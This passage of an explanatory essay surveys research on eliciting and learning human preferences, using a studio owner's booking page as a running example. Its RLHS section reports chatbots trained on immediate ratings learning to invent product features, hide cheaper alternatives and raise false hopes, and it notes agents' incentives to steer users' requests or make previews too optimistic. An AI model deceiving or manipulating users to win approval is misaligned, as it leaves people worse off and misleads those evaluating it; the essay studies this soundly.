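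Kim and colleagues then asked 75 people to write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the one with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. People also rated their finished writing higher with the trained version, and were satisfied earlier in the conversation. Some said it "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options overwhelming. The study suggests that people like working this way, but they may have been satisfied because they discovered what they wanted or just because the model wrote well.

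### Questions, examples and explanations

The tree treats all requirements alike once the user is ready for them. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that different features call for different kinds of help. Somebody buying their first hiking boots can say what they want to spend, but may not know that the depth of the tread affects which ground they can safely walk on. Saracay and colleagues borrow three categories from the economics of information:

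- **Search features** are ones on which people already know their preference, such as price. The agent only has to ask.
- **Experience features** are ones that people have to see before they know what they like. The agent has to show examples.
- **Credence features** are ones that people need some technical knowledge to judge, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell. The agent has to explain.

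In the CoPref user model, an example or an explanation can also settle a search feature, but a question can never settle the other two kinds of feature.

In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and were each asked ten questions about features such as the neckline and the material. They could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All 25 asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. These results show that the help allowed people to answer, but not that they would have been happy with the sweater, since any written preference counted as a success.

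Saracay and colleagues also built CoShop, a benchmark in which AI agents help simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. Each shopper's target is the last item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The agent can talk to the shopper for up to five turns. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences formed so far. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target, so it has to find the right item and teach the shopper enough to recognise it.

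The experiment tested five models released between April 2025 and February 2026: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper form them. The best result in any category in this second condition was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothes. Both companies have since released stronger models, which these scores don't cover.

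Some of Sonnet's drop would have happened with any shopper who left things unsaid. The GPT-5.2 results separate this effect from that of unformed preferences. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when shoppers could answer every question and 27.7% when they needed examples or explanations for some features, so unformed preferences lowered its success rate by about 29 points.

The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but they hardly ever explained anything, even though their instructions included a summary of the theory. They also described their examples poorly, often repeating features the shopper had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. This is encouraging, because describing an example fully takes little effort.

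Some of the failures may come from the way the simulation works. Saracay and colleagues sorted the features for each shopper based on the customer's past purchases, which made the author's name a credence feature for all 100 book buyers. But most readers could name an author they like without a technical explanation.

### Eight decisions about a booking page

Both sets of rules can be applied to the owner's page. Suppose it involves eight decisions, and that she needs the following help with them:

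| Decision | What she needs |
| --- | --- |
| Do students pay online or at the door? | A question |
| How far ahead can they book? | A question |
| Which classes should the page list? | A question |
| Calendar or plain list? | A draft |
| Waiting list or none? | A draft |
| Who gets a place when somebody cancels? | A draft, once she has chosen a waiting list |
| What if two students book the last place at once? | An explanation |
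| How long should the studio keep students' details? | An explanation |

Questions alone settle three of the eight decisions. A first pair of drafts brings the total to five. The decision about cancelled places comes below the waiting list in the tree, so settling it takes a second draft, which brings the total to six. An agent that never explains anything would stop there, like the models in CoShop, and the software's defaults would determine the last two decisions.

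An owner who used to run a restaurant might need different help, because they could probably answer a question about waiting lists straight away. Saracay and colleagues found this kind of variation in their study, where gender was the only feature everybody treated the same way.

When the agent described the two pages, the original owner had no settled preference, but she still said P. Neither simulated user would do this, because both are vague or silent about what they haven't discovered. Real people often answer anyway, and the agent cannot tell that the answer is a guess. The sweater study avoided this problem by letting people ask for examples instead of answering. An agent could do the same by offering "I'd have to see it" as one of the replies.

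### When to ask, guess or draft

Eight decisions are manageable, but a real page involves hundreds, and the owner has classes to teach. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) work out when a question is worth the user's time. They assume that there are two types of user with opposite tastes, and that each user departs from their type on any given choice with probability p. The user's score is the number of choices, minus the number of questions they answer, minus the number of wrong guesses.

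Suppose there are ten yes-or-no choices, half of all owners like things simple and the other half like every extra, and p is 0.1. An agent that asks nothing gets five choices wrong on average, so the score is 5. If it asks one question, each of the other nine choices matches the answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The agent then gets 9 × 0.18 = 1.62 wrong on average, and the score is 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38. A second question lowers the score to 6.56, because it takes up the owner's time and doesn't, on average, improve the agent's guesses about the remaining choices. If p is 0.4, one answer predicts the rest so poorly that it is better not to ask at all.

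Suppose instead that 90% of owners like things simple, and p is 0.1 again. Guessing scores 8.2 on average and one question still scores 7.38, so the agent should guess. But it would then get nine of ten choices wrong for each of the other 10% of owners. Park and colleagues find a similar conflict in data on how 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. With a smaller penalty per question, 0.3 of a wrong guess, asking four questions is best for the average person. The more weight they give to the people who do worst, the more questions are worth asking, up to all ten.

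These sums treat all choices as equally important. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a more general rule:

value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

Compared with P, W is better for the owner by 3 if she was ill-informed at first, and worse by 2 if the drafts swayed her. If the agent thinks these explanations equally likely and keeps W, the expected result is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, counting P as zero. If the agent could tell from her booking records which explanation is right, it would keep W half the time and switch to P the other half, and the expected result would be 1.5. Asking for the records is therefore worthwhile if the burden on her of finding them is less than the difference, 1. By the same rule, asking a question she cannot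 answer has no value, even if the subject is important.

M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to ask more valuable questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details, and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. They then asked 76 people to reproduce a photograph using an image generator, with the assistant asking questions until the person chose to stop. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, spent about a minute and a half less on each picture, and got a closer match. The questions were longer, so people read and wrote more in total. But these people could look at the photograph at any time, so they could find the answer to each question there. M R and colleagues say that further experiments are needed with people whose preferences are uncertain or still changing.

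The agent should use drafts for decisions where the owner has nothing to look at yet. An AI agent can make them easily, so the main limit is her attention, as it is when software teams show prototypes to their customers. Polish may be a drawback, since Kim and colleagues warn that people find it hard to move away from a result that already looks complete. She would probably learn more from two rough pages than from one beautiful one. The agent can guess about details such as button size, where most owners agree and a mistake is easy to undo. It should be slower to guess about payments, because by the time she notices a mistake, her students may have paid twice.

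### Simulated users who already have an answer

The simulated users in both DiscoverLLM and CoPref have a hidden target. In DiscoverLLM it is a tree taken from an existing story, and in CoShop it is a product somebody has already chosen. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they "model discovery rather than construction", so their assistant can only bring out what the user was already inclined to want. The simulated users in both papers also never change their minds. Saracay and colleagues point out that this makes their shoppers easier to help than real ones.

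The simulations therefore fit the first view better than the second. A simulated user who recognises a cat as the right pet is like Simonson with his pillow.

This may not matter much in a short conversation. Kim and colleagues went through all 75 conversations in their study and found a real change of mind in only four. But these people spent about 15 minutes on a piece of writing for a stranger's experiment, and had little reason to reconsider. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, followed people for longer. They asked 28 students to rate features of jobs, such as a private office or a short commute, before choosing between two imaginary offers. By the time the students chose, their ratings had moved in favour of the job they were choosing. A week later, their ratings of how desirable each feature was had returned to about where they started.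 In a second experiment, with 82 students, the ratings returned in less than 15 minutes. One partial exception was that students in the first experiment still gave less weight to the drawbacks of the job they had chosen.

If the owner says, while choosing W, that she can't stand answering the phone, the agent can use this to finish the page, but it shouldn't record it as a lasting value until she says it again on another day. DiscoverLLM's reward, by contrast, counts every discovery as permanent.

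Without a hidden target, it isn't clear what the reward should count. An agent could talk the owner into six preferences just by choosing which drafts to show her, and it would look as successful as one that helped her work out six of her own. Gregory and colleagues faced the same problem with the lake and responded by judging the procedure. For the booking page, somebody could check whether the agent gave her the right figures about full classes, put as much work into the draft of P as into the draft of W, and mentioned that a waiting list can be a nuisance to run. Neither DiscoverLLM's reward nor CoShop's score includes any of these checks.

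## Third view: defer to people's judgement after the outcome

After a month with the waiting list, the studio owner knows how many students queue for a place, whether the phone rings less, and how annoying it is when somebody takes a cancelled place and doesn't turn up. No draft could have shown her any of this. On the third view, the agent should treat her two earlier answers as forecasts and aim to satisfy the judgement she makes after living with the result.

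This view allows that she may not have formed a preference until the third week. It also makes it harder for an agent to succeed just by talking her into something, because the preference has to last through a month of use. But the agent has to build a page before she can make that judgement.

### Choices that people cannot value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives the strongest argument for distrusting foresight. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Paul imagines somebody whom Dracula invites to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted are delighted with their new lives, but they say that nobody can understand the appeal beforehand. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes what a person cares about and also teaches them what something is like, which no description could have done. For example, nobody can describe light blue to a person who has never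 seen colour.

Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. The usual advice for a big decision is to value each possible outcome, weight it by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. But many people want to decide by what being a parent would be like for them, which they can't know until they are parents. They therefore have no value to put into the sum, and the experience may also change the preferences they would have used to work one out. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that a prediction of what parenthood would be like is not a rational basis for having a child or for staying childless.

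A prospective parent's ignorance is deeper than the owner's. If the owner misjudged how often her classes fill up, she could correct the mistake with a single figure, but a prospective parent can collect any number of figures and still not know what they wanted to find out.

Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Sharadin's point, in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (2015), that parents predictably lose sleep and money, and that plenty of people already know what this feels like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), argue that partial knowledge is often enough to estimate how desirable an experience would be. They also describe a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience but can't say what it was like, yet looking seems perfectly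 rational. Paul replies that people who choose this way are relying on other people's values instead of on what the experience would be like for them.

That reply matters less for an AI agent than for a prospective parent. An agent with ratings from a thousand earlier studio owners could predict this owner's satisfaction without understanding it, as one can predict that the next person will enjoy the box. But the agent would have to know that she resembles those owners. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives the example of a survey in which half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only 10% of those who declined an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural can't assume that she has a 50% chance of finding childbirth miraculous.

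The change in what people care about is harder to deal with. Suppose the owner is again thinking of turning her studio into a school for competitive dancers. She rates the idea at −2 now, but would rate it at +4 after two years. The third view counts only the later rating. Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposes a weighted total of what a person values at different times. If the later rating has weight w and the present one has weight 1 − w, the total is −2(1 − w) + 4w, which is positive when w is more than a third. Adding the ratings only works if both use the same scale, which is difficult to establish, and Paul objects that the proposal treats a person's future self like somebody else.

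Paul also wonders whether Dracula's bite has twisted the vampires' desires. If it has, their satisfaction is poor evidence that becoming a vampire is a good idea. The argument therefore gives people a stronger reason to distrust their predictions about big changes than to trust their judgement afterwards. The booking page avoids most of this problem. Paul accepts that small new experiences can also be impossible to imagine, but people can try them and stop if they don't like them.

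### Why rating a reply at once rewards optimism

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, turned the third view into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They observe that the value of advice depends on what happens when somebody acts on it. A rater who scores a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict that outcome, and the conversation itself has influenced the prediction.

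They define two quantities, which in words are:

foresight value = the person's expected utility, according to what they believe after the conversation

hindsight value = the person's expected utility, according to a separate world model

Utility here is the sum of the rewards a person gets over time, with later rewards counting for less. A world model predicts what will happen next. It can be a language model, as long as the developers leave the conversation out of its input.

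Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and none of the three on sale is 8K. Liang and colleagues score the customer 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a television without the required feature. In cases where the purchase has the feature, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable television scores 1.

| | Chatbot admits that none has 8K | Chatbot claims that one has 8K |
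| --- | --- | --- |
| What the customer does | Buys nothing | Buys it |
| Foresight value | 0 | 1 |
| Hindsight value | 0 | −1 |

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these numbers as utilities, they prefer the false claim 73% of the time when they rate the conversation immediately, but only 27% of the time when they know how the purchase turned out. RLHF on the immediate ratings therefore makes false claims more common, even if nobody intends it. Liang and colleagues found that chatbots trained this way tend to exaggerate or invent good features and play down bad ones.

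The two definitions use the same utility and differ only in who predicts the outcome. Hindsight in this sense corrects people's beliefs but doesn't change their preferences, so somebody who holds the first view could adopt the method without giving up that view. The method is less similar to Paul's argument than it seems, because the parents in that argument may also want different things afterwards.

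### Showing the outcome before the rating

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and it would be wrong to make raters suffer bad ones. Liang and colleagues simulate them instead:

1. A customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy option A, B, C or nothing.
2. The world model simulates what happens next. For example, the television turns out not to have 8K.
3. The customer sees this outcome and then says which of two shops gave better service.
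4. The developers train the chatbot on these comparisons with the usual RLHF algorithms.

In the main version, "partial hindsight", the customer learns only a few things, such as whether the item they bought has the feature they needed, while in "oracle hindsight" they learn everything. The world model can be wrong about the television, but the chatbot can't improve its score by making the customer more hopeful about it.

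The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each conversation there were three options, with eight features that only the chatbot could look up. The chatbots were two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and served as the world model. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. The results for Llama-2-7B on shopping, trained with a separate reward model, were:

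| When the simulated customers gave feedback | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average true utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A customer who never buys anything scores 0, so after ordinary training this chatbot was worse than getting no advice and buying nothing. After hindsight training, it was somewhat useful. The last row suggests that the simulator doesn't need to be very good, at least when the outcome is as simple as whether a product has a feature. Ordinary training also raised immediate satisfaction and lowered true utility on the restaurant and course tasks.

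Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with a version of Llama-3-8B trained in one of the two ways. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy anything and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

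| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, although one chatbot left its customers much worse off. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss something important. But the researchers chose the requirements, and nobody took a television home. The study therefore shows that hindsight exposes false claims, not that it helps people discover what they like. For example, no participant could get the 8K screen they asked for and then find that they never noticed the difference.

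A smaller check compared the simulated customers with 30 real people. In each of the ten scenarios, most of them agreed with Llama-3.1-70B about which shop was better. But a majority vote doesn't show how many people disagreed, and the scenarios again supplied the requirement. *Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 follow-up, studied the chatbots that Liang and colleagues had trained with ordinary RLHF and found further evidence that this training makes models indifferent to the truth.

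### People who learn by trying things

The simulated customers knew what they needed from the start. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied how a machine can help somebody who doesn't. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem about learning by trial and error. It resembles a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, where a player has to balance trying new machines ("arms") against returning to the best one so far. In the assistive version, a person and a robot play together:

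1. The person suggests an arm, based on the results they have seen.
2. The robot pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and how good the result was. The robot sees only the suggestions, never the results.

The aim is to keep regret low. Regret here isn't a feeling, but the total shortfall compared with always pulling the best arm.

Chan and colleagues show how this can go wrong using a case with two arms, one of which the person already understands. Suppose the owner knows that she is happy with the plain page P in half of all weeks. She would be happy with the waiting-list page W in 80% of weeks, but she doesn't know this. She tries W, and the first week is a bad one. Her average for W is now 0, so she asks for P. An agent that provides whichever page she has asked for most often will soon settle on P. Neither of them tries W again, so she never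 finds out that the first week was unusual.

If the agent treats her requests as reports of a fixed preference with some random noise, it becomes more confident every week that she prefers P. An agent that accounted for her still learning what she likes could keep W for another four weeks. She would have an 82% chance of being happy in at least three of them, which would bring her average for W above one half and lead her to ask for it. But the agent would have overruled her requests for P during those four weeks, and the model does not penalize this because regret only counts good and bad weeks. A real agent should explain that one week is too little evidence and let her decide.

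Chan and colleagues also tested which kinds of learner make good partners, using simulated people, four arms and 50 rounds. One of the crudest strategies did well with the robot's help. The person asks for the same arm after a good result and a random different one after a bad result. Without help this performs badly, because even the best arm has bad rounds and the person switches after each one. But each request reveals how the last round went, so the robot can keep its own records and use them to choose the arm. With help, this learner's regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner working alone. The best learner did slightly worse with help, which Chan and colleagues attributed to imperfect training of the robot. Across strategies, regret with help was lower when the person's first few requests revealed more about which arm was best.

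An owner who complains as soon as something goes wrong may be easier to help than one who silently keeps count of the problems until she is sure. Kahneman thought people would trust the answers they gave when calm, but an agent trying to learn from outcomes can make good use of hasty reactions too. Unlike the robot, the agent can also ask the owner how her week went, which gets the same information without changing the page.

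When the robot wrongly assumed that the person already knew what they liked, four of the five kinds of learner did worse than they would have alone. A wrong assumption about how the person was learning could also do harm. The study doesn't show which strategy real people resemble. Its simulated people were also discovering fixed preferences, since each arm's payout rate stayed the same throughout.

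*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) clarifies the limits of what an observer can infer from watching somebody learn, as when a film service watches a customer try several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall shrinks to zero over time, it can identify the best option, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better that option is. An agent could therefore learn that the owner likes W most and still not know whether W is worth an extra fee. If the agent can make the more specific assumption that she follows the noisy-choice rule and her estimates become accurate, it can also recover the sizes of the differences.

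Helping somebody learn can also make things worse at first. Noti and Donahue (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model an algorithm that selects which facts a person considers, for example by recommending diagnostic tests to a doctor. It can select the most informative facts, which the doctor may misread until he or she learns how much those facts matter, or facts that fit what the doctor already understands. The better choice depends on how much the future matters and how well the person learns.

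*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) returns to the assumption that the person knows their own preference in each round. The preference can change from one round to the next, but the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant can't affect it. The paper proves that without this restriction, there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well. The restriction rules out preferences that form in response to what the assistant produces.

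### Late, simulated and one-sided feedback

How long should an agent wait for somebody's verdict? Liang and colleagues prove that a comparison based on N further steps can differ from the full long-run comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Suppose a step is a week, γ is 0.9, and the best and worst possible weeks differ by 1. The possible error is 9 at the start, 5.9 after four weeks and 0.04 after a year. These are worst cases, and most booking pages will show their main faults much sooner. But a developer who wants to release a new model every few months can't wait a year for each rating.

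Waiting for a person's judgement doesn't help when the outcome is permanent. Parents give their verdict when they already have a child, and if an owner discovers that the page has deleted her students' details, her disapproval won't restore them. In such cases the agent has to rely on other people's hindsight or on a simulation.

Simulating hindsight separately from the conversation takes away the chatbot's incentive to raise false hopes, but the simulator can still make mistakes. If it wrongly predicts that waiting lists need no attention from the owner, every rating of W will be too high. It is also much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K than whether somebody will be glad of a new way of working. For transformative experiences, a written outcome is just another description, and Paul argues that descriptions aren't enough. Liang and colleagues themselves say that long chains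 of consequences will need simulations that adapt to the user and the situation.

Some researchers are extending simulation anyway. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues project how a model's advice could spread through society over time. They also offer 100 scenarios for testing whether models foresee indirect harms. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes that agents show users several simulated futures, with their risks and trade-offs, before acting. The owner could then look at a simulation of a likely month with each page, as well as the two drafts. But here the agent that suggests the actions also produces the previews. If its training rewards her approval, it has an incentive to make the previews too optimistic. Liang and colleagues used a separate world model to avoid this problem.

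Even accurate hindsight usually covers only the option a person chose. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A was suitable, and the customer bought it. The customer would have found that A did have adjustable racks, but not that they had overpaid by $180. Training with partial hindsight discourages false claims about the product a customer buys, but the chatbot can still learn to hide the alternatives.

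### The booking page after a month

On the third view, "glad of W" counts for more than either of the owner's earlier answers, and the agent should leave W up. On the first view, the agent might have to switch to P if it thought the drafts had swayed her. But she isn't comparing W with P, which she has never used, and she may be glad because she has got used to W or had a good month by chance.

To get a real comparison, the agent could suggest a month with P. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that P would suit her better by 2 a month, and a 70% chance that it would suit her worse by 3. The trial month would then leave her worse off by 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5 on average. If a month is enough to tell which page is better, she would keep P only if it suited her better, which is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 on average for every month after that. These gains would make up for the expected loss within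 three months of the trial ending, and she may keep the page for years.

This leaves out the trouble of changing the page twice, and the students who would lose their places in the queue. A less disruptive test is to count from last month's bookings how many students would have found a class full on P and had to ring her. The count would be fairly reliable because the agent already has the records, but she would still have to guess how much the calls would have bothered her.

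## Fourth view: preferences are the wrong thing to infer

The first three views disagree about which of the studio owner's reactions to trust, but each ends with a ranking of P and W that the agent should act on. Supporters of the fourth view think that if her ranking depends on when and how somebody asks, no version of it should be the agent's goal. They would still let the agent use her answers as evidence, but they would judge the agent by something else, such as whether it behaves as a good assistant would, how it changes what she wants over time, or how many options it leaves her.

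### How alignment papers treat values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, checked how common the practice criticized here is. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential alignment papers. They worked down from the most cited, discarded any that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two members of the team read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

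| Finding | Share of papers | How often readers agreed on the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Treats preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Neither defines nor describes "values" | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

The last finding is weak, because the readers disagreed about half the time. The third is also less certain than it looks, because the readers' 75% agreement is not much better than chance. Two people who each answered "no definition" for a random 79% of the papers would still agree on 67% of them. The findings about preferences and utility are firmer.

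Three of the audit's four starting papers have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so the papers that cite them were likely to use preferences. Smart and colleagues find the 87% unsurprising, since RLHF works by maximising a learned score. The audit is therefore good evidence about research that developed around RLHF, and weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole. But *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, also found that definitions of value alignment were often shallow or missing.

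### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the most detailed argument against this practice. They start from a distinction that philosophers make between thin and thick concepts. "Better" is thin, because people can use it to rank two options without describing either. "Healthy", "honest" and "beautiful" are thick, because they describe a thing as well as praising it. People mostly reach their preferences by applying thick concepts, in a process that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide into three steps:

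1. **Evaluate.** The owner judges each page on separate grounds, such as how many phone calls it saves her and how welcoming it is to students.
2. **Commensurate.** She weighs these grounds against each other, as far as she can, in the circumstances she is in.
3. **Decide.** She picks a page using whatever ranking results.

On this account, she constructs her preference in the second step, and a draft can change it by drawing her attention to a new reason or changing how she weighs her reasons. An agent that records only "W over P" loses most of this. If she chose W because the phone rings while she is teaching, an agent can guess from that reason, but not from her ranking alone, that she would also like students to cancel by text message.

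Somebody who believes in stable underlying values could accept all of this. The disagreement is about whether people can always finish the second step.

### When neither option is better

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who can either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person's preferences may be incomplete, meaning that they neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good.

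A single utility number cannot represent this. Suppose the owner is still wondering whether to turn her studio into a school for competitive dancers, and cannot say which would be better. If the two options had different numbers, she would prefer one of them. If they had the same number, she would be indifferent, and any small improvement to the school would make her choose it. But suppose somebody offers her a better coach for the school. She would rather have the school with this coach than without, yet she still can't choose between the school and the studio, so the numbers can't be equal either.

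Two numbers per option work better. Suppose she cares about company and achievement, and thinks company should count for between 40% and 60% of the total, but has no view on where in that range.

| | Company | Achievement | Total if company counts for 40% | Total if company counts for 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studio | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| School | 1 | 7 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| School with better coach | 1 | 8 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

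The better coach improves the school at every weight in the range, so she prefers the school with that coach. But the studio loses to both versions of the school at 40% and beats both at 60%, so she has no preference between the studio and either version. An agent that had to use a single weight might use the midpoint, 50%, conclude that the studio is better by 5.0 to 4.5, and steer her towards it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn about this kind of steering, in which AI systems push people into particular careers because their programming ranks those careers highest.

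Some decision theorists consider such gaps irrational because they seem to let other people exploit her. Suppose she has the school with the better coach. She doesn't prefer it to the studio, so she might swap. She doesn't prefer the studio to the school with the ordinary coach, so she might swap again and end up with something definitely worse than what she started with. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Thornley's (2023) reply that she can protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap.

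They also cite experiments in which people did have incomplete preferences, so the problem is real, but how often it arises is less clear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people can usually weigh quality against cost when buying groceries, or time against comfort when planning a trip, and that a single score is then reasonable for an AI system with a narrow task. Choosing a booking page is probably more like buying groceries than like emigrating.

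### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that if preferences can be incomplete and keep changing, an AI system should follow standards suited to its role rather than inferred preferences. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. In their rough description, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that a preference in one context carries over to another. It helps people make hard choices with better information, without pretending to know the answer. It lets their values develop without manipulating them, and it takes other people's interests into account.

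They think RLHF already does something like this. A rater who picks the clearer of two explanations of a tax form probably has no use for either. The rater is judging how well each reply does its job, so developers are teaching the model a standard for explanations, even if they say it is learning human preferences. This is a fair point about what the ratings mean, but it doesn't make them more reliable. The annotator who gave one greeting three very different scores was also judging how well a reply did its job.

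Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a use for incomplete preferences in the agent itself. An agent rewarded for each request it fulfils has an incentive to talk the owner into making easier requests. They suggest building agents that compare outcomes within a series of tasks but have no preference between one series and another. Such an agent would try to build a good page if the owner asked for a page, but would not care whether she asked for a page or a poster. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale, and they present the paper as a research agenda, with no experiments.

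### Governing how preferences change

A list of good habits doesn't show an agent how much it may change the owner's mind. Kanwal and Tran try to answer this question with a method they call Constructive Alignment. They borrow from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, and build on formal models in which a person's reward function can change. Their model has five parts:

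- x is the state of the world, such as how full her classes are.
- θ is what she wants, from short-term wants to values.
- b is what she believes about the world.
- a is the agent's action, such as building W.
- m is the design of the interaction, such as whether she sees one draft or two.

At each step, all five together determine the probabilities of what comes next:

(next x, next θ, next b) ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m)

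In ordinary reinforcement learning, what she wants would be a fixed reward function outside the system. Here it is part of what the agent affects. The agent still tries to maximise an estimate of her well-being over the whole period, but it may only act in ways that meet five constraints:

1. **Inner coherence.** It must not create too much conflict between the layers of what she wants, for example by helping her earn more for her family in a way that leaves no time for them.
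2. **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
3. **Bounded influence.** Her preferences must not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
4. **Epistemic integrity.** Her factual beliefs must not, on average, become less accurate.
5. **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the agent is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

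Whether an agent meets the third constraint depends on how long a preference change lasts and which baseline is used. The agent measures the gap between her expected preferences and the baseline at each step, and the sum of these gaps must stay within a budget. Suppose seeing W makes her like extra features 2 points more on some scale, and that this lasts. If the budget is 10 and each step is a month, the agent breaks the constraint in the sixth month, although her taste changed only once and she may be happy about it. But if the baseline is a human web designer who would also have shown her W, the gap is zero. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the situation, and suggest comparing an AI teacher's influence with a human tutor's.

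They cite extensive research showing that preferences change, including a study of their own in which correcting students' mistaken beliefs changed their preferences about education. This evidence supports the premise, but they have not tested the method. They leave open how to measure θ, how large the budget should be and how to estimate well-being. They also say their five constraints are only one possible set and reflect normative choices. The method is therefore a clear list of what a developer would have to decide, but nobody yet knows whether an agent that followed it would treat people better.

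### More options, whatever she wants

The economist Robert Sugden, who doubted Kahneman's idea of true selves, made a simpler proposal while working on a different problem. Economists often defend markets by arguing that they satisfy people's preferences, but this defense is difficult to make if people have no coherent preferences. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Sugden suggested judging economic systems by people's opportunities instead, and he developed the idea in his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He argues that having more options is in people's interest because it lets them act on whatever they want at the time they choose.

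Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* explains this with a pension. A 30-year-old can see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one, and a financial adviser can recommend it, without either of them knowing whether the 30-year-old will want to spend it on a world cruise, on their children's first homes or on stray dogs. The argument also doesn't require the person's wishes at 70 to agree with their wishes at 30. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* adds that people can regard their future preferences as their own even when they can't predict them.

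Sugden was writing about markets and public policy, but an assistant built on his criterion would give the owner a page with a waiting list and a switch to turn the list off. It would store her records in a format other software can read, so that she could move to another product. If she asked for P on Monday and W on Tuesday, it would provide each in turn without trying to work out which request was the mistake.

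For one person, the criterion ranks two sets of options only when one contains the other. A choice of P or W is better than P alone, whatever she turns out to want. But if the agent has time to add a waiting list or online payment but not both, neither resulting set contains the other, so the agent needs another reason to pick one.

More options may also be little help to people who don't know what they want. Mitrouchev, in *Normative Economics Without the Concept of Preference*, gives the example of somebody with a phone and a laptop who needs time to work out whether they want a tablet too. Websites that compare products can help, but then people have to choose between the websites. Sugden thinks critics exaggerate this problem. An experiment suggested that shoppers buy less jam when they can sample 24 kinds instead of six, but later studies failed to replicate it, and Amazon succeeds by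 offering an enormous range. Mitrouchev replies that advertising and imitation also help explain which businesses succeed.

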